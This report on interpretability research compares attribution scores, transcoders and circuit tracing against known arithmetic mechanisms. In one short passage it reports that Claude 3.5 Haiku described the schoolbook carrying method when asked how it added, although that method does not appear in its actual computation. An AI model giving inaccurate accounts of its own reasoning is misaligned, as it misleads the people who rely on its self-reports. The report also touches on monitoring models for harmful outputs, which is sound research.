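For the Clock, the integrated gradients score from cos(wa) to the intermediate feature cos(w(a+b)) is ½·cos(wa)·cos(wb). Suppose a researcher has recorded this score on many pairs (a, b) and suspects that it is a polynomial of degree 2 in the four sines and cosines. Ordinary least squares can find the polynomial's 15 coefficients. One solution has a coefficient of ½ for cos(wa)·cos(wb) and zero for every other term.

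The solution is not unique. Because cos²(wa) + sin²(wa) = 1 for every real a, adding any multiple of cos²(wa) + sin²(wa) − 1 to a fitted formula leaves its predictions unchanged but changes its derivatives with respect to cos(wa) and sin(wa). The same applies to b. A researcher could prefer the formula with the fewest terms, but the data don't favor it over the others.

The fit also depends on the family of formulas we choose. A polynomial in the whole numbers a and b would need a degree of at least 100 to follow the wave at frequency 52, which changes sign at almost every step. With enough terms, such a polynomial could match every recorded score, but we would still learn nothing about angles from it.

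Recording scores as functions lets us recover the formula, but for modular addition this has no clear advantage over fitting the activations directly, as Nanda and colleagues did.

### Testing the formula in the network

Swaroop rebuilt networks from extracted phases. The rebuilt networks achieved substantial accuracy on unseen pairs even when the originals had only memorised their training examples, so a working formula has to be compared with the network it came from.

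Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a set of axioms for this comparison. They divide both the network and its description into matching stages. One map translates the network's activations into the description's terms, such as cos(wa), and another translates them back. Four axioms then set out what has to agree:

- Prefix equivalence: running the description from the start up to any stage gives the same result as translating the network's activations at that stage.
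- Component equivalence: a single stage of the description gives the right result when it starts from the network's own previous activations.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing all stages up to some point with the description leaves the network's final answer unchanged.
- Component replaceability: replacing any single stage leaves the final answer unchanged.

Each axiom allows an error rate ε. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

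The prefix axioms matter because errors can add up across stages. If each of ten stages fails on at most 1% of inputs, the whole description could fail on up to 10%. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues gave evidence resembling the two component axioms, but none for the prefix axioms.

Their main example is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables. They say the first layer collects the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second check whether particular assignments of true and false satisfy the formula. The network outputs yes if any of these neurons is active.

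The paper compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. A learning program produced decision trees, and a simpler method listed the assignments that activate each neuron.

| Error rate ε | Decision trees | Lists of assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| Keeping the final answer after replacement | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |

The lists predict the neurons less accurately but preserve the answer better. A researcher who tested only final answers would therefore choose the less accurate description of what happens inside the network. The replacement also worked less well unless active neurons were set to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as active. Without this amplification, the error rates rose to 0.249 and 0.135.

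Palumbo and colleagues tested the formula on Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network in three stages: the sines and cosines of the operands, those of the sum, and the final answer. They learned the translation maps from the training pairs. The error rate was 0.000335, which corresponds to no failures on the roughly 8,900 test pairs.

This result depends on which values count as equal. The axioms compare exact values, but sines and cosines are continuous, so the researchers had to group them. At the first stage, they rounded to three decimal places. At the second, they treated two states as equal if both led to the same results in the rest of the network and the rest of the description. When they rounded the second stage to one decimal place instead, ε was 1, the worst possible value.

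The network's intermediate values therefore do not match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) even to one decimal place, but the differences do not affect the answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that grouping states by their effects limits how well the equivalence axioms can check a network's internal computation. A description based on the Pizza algorithm's intermediate values would probably satisfy the axioms too, if it led to the right answers.

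Two further axioms would require that a compiler could turn the description back into a network, either with the same design or with exactly the same weights. Palumbo and colleagues leave these for future work.

### Which steps need an idea?

Much of this work is mechanical once someone has made a few choices.

| Step | What a program can compute | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring pairs | Second derivatives or finite changes | The amount of smoothing or the reference inputs |
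| Choosing a basis | Fourier transforms and singular directions | An order for the numbers, or the idea of looking for circles |
| Fitting a formula | The best coefficients | A family of formulas |
| Testing it | Error rates after replacement | The stages, and the differences to ignore |

An automated search can make some of these choices. For example, a standard learning program produced the decision trees, but Palumbo and colleagues chose its inputs, the 32 possible assignments, after noticing that individual neurons responded to particular assignments. A program could similarly try the ordinary Fourier transform and the one for multiplication and keep whichever gives the sparser result, but it would succeed only if the right transform were on its list.

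Explaining why many small parts add up to something simple may be the hardest step to automate. Yip and colleagues could measure the neurons' phases mechanically, but they had to imagine a layer with infinitely many neurons to see the sum as an integral, an idea that a better fit to each neuron would not have produced.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this kind of explanation. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. The paper shows how to turn a crosscoder into a proof of an upper bound on a model's error, without writing a new proof by hand for each model. For whole models, the bounds are still too loose to be informative, partly because features interact inside the neurons.

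The paper therefore trains crosscoders with a penalty on these interactions. In one layer of a small language model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full feature set's performance with the penalty, compared with 10% without it. Modular addition would be hard for this approach. If the features are the waves of the two operands, each neuron depends on both, and keeping only the stronger would remove the interaction that produces the sum.

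## What follows for models whose algorithm nobody knows?

Nobody has a formula for a large language model that they could check its attribution scores against. Researchers still compute gradient scores between the model's features, arrange them in attribution graphs and use the graphs to explain how the model produced a particular word. In modular addition, the scores measured influence well, but most of what researchers knew about the function came from other sources, and the same may be true of attribution graphs.

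### How an attribution graph is built

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method first replaces the model's neurons with the features of a transcoder. The paper uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' outputs in that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to predict those outputs accurately, with a penalty on active features so that few are active at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token (a word or part of a word).

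The substitute is imperfect. When they replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they want to explain:

1. They add the transcoder's error on that prompt back in at every layer, so that all activations and outputs match the original model exactly.

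2. They freeze the attention weights, and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations, at their values for that prompt.

3. They compute an edge from each active feature to each later one:

   edge from s to t = activation of s × derivative of t's input with respect to s

This is gradient times activation. After step 2, each feature's input is a weighted sum of the activations that feed directly into it, so the derivative is constant and integrated gradients from zero would give the same edges. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so completeness holds and products are no longer counted twice.

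Freezing attention hides why the model copied from one position rather than another, and Ameisen and colleagues report that this makes the graph "essentially useless" for many prompts. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter of the correct option but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues developed query-key attributions to address this problem.

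An edge of 3 means that one feature supplied 3 units of another's input on this prompt. It does not show what either feature detects. To work that out, the researchers read texts on which a feature is active, look at which tokens it promotes and write a label. They also group similar features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

Still, these graphs contain more than the interaction graphs of earlier sections. The edges have signs, and we know the rule that combines them. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total passes a threshold. If the weights were the same for every prompt, this rule would define each feature as a function of earlier ones. The part of the derivative that does not pass through attention is the same for every prompt. But many of these fixed weights are large between features that are never active together, where they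 have no effect, so a list of the strongest weights is hard to interpret.

### Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku outputs 95. The graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for this prompt has several parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination of digits, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other paths approximate the size of the sum. For example, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The paths join in the last layers to give 95. When researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not appear in the graph.

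Most of this description rests on plots of the features' activity. The researchers ran all 10,000 prompts with operands from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the "=" sign on a grid, with one operand on each axis. Diagonal stripes mean the feature depends on the sum, and a regular lattice means it depends on last digits. Each plot is a functional description of the feature on these prompts, because it gives the feature's value for every one of them.

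Idealised versions of three of the features show why one prompt is not enough:

| Feature | 36 + 59 | 37 + 58 | 26 + 49 | 30 + 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operand ends in 6, the other in 9 | active | silent | active | silent |
| The sum ends in 5 | active | active | active | silent |
| The sum is near 92 | active | active | silent | active |

All three are active on 36 + 59, so their activity on that prompt does not distinguish them. Over the whole grid, the first is active on 200 prompts and the second on 1,000.

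The researchers made this mistake. Before they had the plots, they labelled features from examples of ordinary text and thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually followed. They also had trouble telling apart features that track size at different levels of precision. Addition is an easy case for labelling, and they expect more trouble with features related to refusing requests, which come in dozens of gradations and can't be plotted on a grid.

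The plots also helped explain why the model needs an intermediate step. If a feature receives a weighted sum of information about the operands a and b, its input has the form f(a) + g(b). The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active on both of the first two, it must be active on at least one of the others, so it cannot respond only to sums of 5. Ameisen and colleagues call features such as the one for 6 and 9 lookup-table features. These respond to particular combinations of inputs, and a later layer can join several of them into a feature for the sum.

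To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of a group of features and measured the effect on later groups. Reversing a last-digit feature suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features did the opposite. With the feature for 6 reversed, Haiku answered 98 with high confidence, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But reversing the feature for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that would match 6 + 6, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such matches. The interventions are good evidence for two largely separate paths on this prompt, but they do not test whether each feature follows its label on the other 9,999 prompts.

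To get a more general account, the researchers combined the plots with the fixed weights. After they kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 and 9 and for 7 and 8. These weights come much closer to a rule for the last digit than the edges for 36 + 59 do, but the researchers needed the plots to identify what the weights connect.

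Even a complete plot covers only one kind of prompt. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in astronomical tables and in academic citations, where a volume number ending in 6 and a journal's founding date together imply a year ending in 5. In one citation, replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The feature has the same function there, but the researchers could not have known from the plot to look for it in citations.

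*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is the closest thing to the modular addition comparison in a language model. It uses a task that other researchers had partly explained in GPT-2 small. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Researchers had already found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire built a graph for this prompt and then plotted the influential features' effects over about 100 starting years.

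Text examples and plots disagreed for many features. In the texts, the feature with the strongest edge to the answer 18 seemed to respond to the later of several dates. In the plot, it promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was 11, although in ordinary text it was active before many numbers below 30. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for the task. Goodfire suspects that plotting each feature in isolation misses how features work together, and notes that it chose the features using a single prompt.

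### Rotation or a collection of heuristics?

Other researchers describe the same skill as rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for different numbers had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The activations also contained a part that grew steadily with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of a itself and of the waves

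cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with steady growth makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. It uses nine quantities per number.

They tested the fit by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first operand, replaced that operand's activation with the fitted activation for the right operand, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose.

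| Replacement for the operand's activation | Rise in the right answer's logit, at the best layer |
|---|---|
| The actual activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| Same number of principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no such effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the waves when it adds. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, principal components did better than the helix, so number representations probably contain more than the helix.

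Kantamneni and Tegmark then argue that the models use the Clock. At the last token, a helix in a + b described GPT-J's activations well, and at some layers, patching with its nine quantities worked better than patching with 27 principal components. They infer that attention moves the operands' helices to the last token and that neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum. The evidence for the sum's helix is good, but it does not distinguish the Clock from other algorithms. In modular addition, the Pizza and a layer that approximates an integral also end with cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)).

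*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) had instead explained arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the operands or the result and together make the right answer more likely. Ameisen and colleagues found similar patterns in Haiku, connected in several stages.

These two accounts overlap more than they seem to, as an original calculation shows. For a whole number n, take

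0.1 + 0.2·cos(2π(n−5)/10) + 0.2·cos(2π(n−5)/5) + 0.1·cos(2π(n−5)/2)

This sum of waves from the helix equals 0.6 if n ends in 5 and never exceeds 0.23 otherwise. A neuron that subtracts 0.3 and applies ReLU is therefore active on exactly the numbers ending in 5. On a plot, it looks like a heuristic about last digits, even though it is computed from the helix. Evidence for either the heuristics or the helix is therefore not evidence against the other.

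The accounts do differ on how the sum comes about, which suggests two experiments. In the Clock, each circle works separately, so moving the first operand along its period-5 circle should change only the sum's position on that circle. A lookup feature for 6 and 9 needs the whole last digit, so the same change should also disturb the sum's period-2 component, which records whether it is even. (Periods 10 and 5 would make a worse test, because ReLU neurons can produce a wave at double the frequency by themselves.)

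The other experiment is to delete one component and rerun all 10,000 sums. Deleting a lookup feature should mostly affect the 200 sums with the last digits it responds to. If groups of neurons carry out a rotation together, deleting one neuron should do a little damage to many sums. The interventions on 36 + 59 cannot distinguish these two cases because they cover only one sum.

Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary, since separate calculations for last digit and size resemble circles with short and long periods. They also found features they could not describe in Fourier terms, such as one for numbers beginning with 95. But they acknowledge that some of their less important features may be artefacts of the transcoder splitting a periodic representation.

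Newer work supports more than one account. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18 that compute sums from Fourier features, which supports a compact mechanism. Changing the answer by adjusting those features required a scaling factor of 10, which the paper takes as a sign that the features may not fully override later computation. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons that track the sum's last digit, its tens digit and whether it is even, as the heuristics account would predict.

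*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that Fourier structure is universal in the number representations of language models, but that models with similar representations can differ fundamentally in functional structure. When models learn addition from scratch with each number as a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting representation depends on the optimiser. So there may be no single answer for all language models. *Close enough?* (2026) also reviews evidence for separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It describes a model by Wen and colleagues in which noise pushes a carry signal across a digit boundary, so errors in long sums tend to be off by one. Researchers can also compare the accounts using patterns of error, which they can collect without access to the network's activations.

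### Can a graph match the behaviour and show the wrong mechanism?

The corrected model behind an attribution graph always gives the same output as the original model on the graph's prompt, because step 1 forces it to. Matching outputs are therefore no evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the two models to work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues test for this by changing features in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grow considerably over further layers. A separate test compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

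Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which we know the right mechanism. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The inputs are mostly zeros, with occasional random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer normally finds the same neurons. Olah then made one input p, which starts with three 1s and is zero elsewhere, appear repeatedly in the training data. With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed an extra feature that recognises p and outputs p in one step:

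p·ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

The original layer has no such feature. It treats p like any other input.

The memorising feature appears because training penalises active features. Without it, the model needs three active features to represent p, one for each 1, but with it the model needs only one. The resulting reduction in penalty grows with p's frequency and the penalty's strength, and Olah found that the product of these two determines whether the feature forms.

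The derivatives reveal the difference. With λ = 1 and b = 2, numbers chosen here for illustration, the feature outputs (1, 1, 1) on the first three places of p, which is correct. If we lower x₁ to 0.7, the original layer outputs (0.7, 1, 1), but the feature outputs (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). At p, the derivatives of the three outputs with respect to the three inputs are

| | Original layer | Memorising feature |
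|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore penalised the difference between the two tables, which are the Jacobians of the original layer and its substitute. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take too much computation, so the penalty compares their effects on random vectors, which gives the same result on average. The memorising feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were still slightly wrong.

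Olah presents this as a preliminary, low-confidence result. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large derivatives but are barely active. An exact match may also not be desirable in language models. One feature there can be spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, so part of the Jacobian reflects this sharing rather than the feature's own role.

A further limit is that two formulas can have identical outputs and Jacobians on all the data and still differ elsewhere. For example, if the Clock formula is treated as a function of the two coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), adding any multiple of (cos²(wa) + sin²(wa) − 1)² changes neither its value nor its first derivatives at any whole number a. Matching outputs and Jacobians are more informative for a single ReLU layer, because its Jacobian is a sum of contributions from the active neurons' weights.

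*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, concerns the type of transcoder used for Haiku. Its test model has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

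One neuron in each pair outputs 1 if the two inputs differ. The second layer adds all four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 only if the inputs differ in both pairs.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph made from it would omit the intermediate step, even though cutting the connection between the original layers destroys the answer. A transcoder trained to predict each layer separately kept both steps.

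The shortcut arises because the training penalty increases little when an early feature that is already active also writes to later layers. When the penalty also covers the size of what a feature writes, writing equally to N layers multiplies the penalty by √N, while using a separate feature in each layer multiplies it by N.

Commenters questioned whether the shortcut matters. One cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested looking for such inputs. The reply was that two circuits could agree on every input and still work differently, and that a transcoder should show how the model solved the task.

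In this case, new inputs do distinguish the two. This report's own example is a simplified one-step version that sums the outputs of four neurons of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs. It matches the two-step model on all 16 inputs. But at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the two-step model outputs 1 and the one-step version outputs 0.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. For a passage from a common software licence, separate transcoders for each layer of Gemma-2-2B suggested that the model relied largely on general grammatical features, with memorisation added. A cross-layer transcoder suggested almost pure memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows which is right and that lookup tables may be impractical for problems with more than 16 possible inputs. They proposed a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to. A commenter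 who had tried something similar on another model saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

The training penalty favours lookup tables in the small model, so the lookup-table features in Haiku could partly reflect the same bias. The argument that one step cannot produce a feature of the sum implies that some intermediate step is needed, but that step need not be a table. Evidence from a model's own neurons avoids the problem because it involves no transcoder. The neurons found in Llama support the features for the sum's digits. Testing the lookup tables would require similar work on Haiku itself.

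### How far the analogy goes

Modular addition differs from language modelling in several ways, most of which make it easier to study. The network has 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one. Two-digit addition has 10,000 pairs, few enough that researchers could plot them all. Adding a third two-digit operand would raise that number to a million, and no complete list of inputs exists for ordinary text.

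The modular addition network also has only one task, so a description of a feature that works for that task covers everything the feature does. Haiku's addition feature, by contrast, is active in citations and tables of measurements.

The greatest advantage in studying modular addition is knowing the mathematics. Researchers knew that the inputs were numbers, that their order mattered and that trigonometry might help. For a feature connected with harmful requests, nobody knows which two quantities to plot against each other. Since researchers could not read the function from attribution scores even with this advantage, they may also fail in harder cases. Their success with Fourier transforms depended on the same advantage, so it is little evidence that they would succeed in those cases.

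But language models could be easier in some respects. Words already have meanings, unlike the arbitrary symbols in modular addition, and a person can often see what twenty passages have in common. Many interactions between features may also be simpler than multiplication, like the nearly linear ones that Farnik and colleagues found. Signed edges with accurate labels would nearly describe such interactions.

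### When scores are enough

Some uses of attribution scores do not require a description of what each component does. A researcher looking for components to switch off needs a ranking that puts the important ones near the top, and can then test those. For monitoring a model, it may be enough that a component's score reliably rises before unwanted behaviour. In modular addition, even the averaged scores would be enough to find the key frequencies.

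Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, provide a practical example, along with an attempt to automate the description of graphs. Their system works on neurons and has four steps:

1. It computes gradient times activation with frozen attention, halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations, and keeps the neurons with high scores.

2. For each neuron, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output.

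3. It groups neurons whose records are similar.

4. One language model writes descriptions of each group and another tries to predict the scores from each description. The system keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

On a question about state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted input scores about as well as an expert's did, with average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779. They predicted effects on the output better than the expert's did, with average correlations of 0.812 and 0.648.

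The researchers then examined a prompt that led Llama-3.1-8B to give dangerous advice about taking unidentified pills in 28% of its responses. Switching off one group of 13 neurons, which responds to the word "pills", raised this rate to 88%. Doubling the activity of another group, which responds to "ridiculous", raised the rate to 90%. Across variants of the prompt, the two groups' scores correlated with the rate of harmful answers at −0.70 and 0.71, respectively. These findings are useful for intervening on the model or monitoring it, even without an account of what the neurons compute.

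Interventions are still necessary, as another group in the same data shows. Removing this group cut the rate of harmful answers from 28% to zero, even though the system had labelled it "medication safety deflection" and the group's score correlated negatively with harmful advice (−0.57). Both the label and the correlation suggest that removing it would make the model less safe.

The descriptions are easier to assess on addition, where Arora and colleagues ran their system on all 10,000 two-digit sums and sorted the neurons into 256 groups. Heatmaps of the groups' scores over both operands were easy to interpret. One group, for example, is mainly active for sums near 40 or 140. The written labels are less precise. In the graph for 18 + 24, four groups have the label "not[correct sums]". Switching off or doubling any single group left 42 as the most likely answer, with a probability of at least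 70%. Many groups contribute to the answer and none is necessary by itself, so it is hard to confirm a label by removing one group.

The automatic check also rates descriptions by how well they predict attribution scores, so even a perfect description of the scores would omit whatever the scores omit. For addition, a stricter check could require a rule that predicts each group's activity on sums the describing model was not shown, and then test that rule by replacing the neurons with it.

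Some researchers have turned to other approaches. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why his team now builds its work around tasks on which researchers can measure success in today's models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method for turning a model's activations into text, on the grounds that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs have taught researchers a lot but produce results that still need interpreting.
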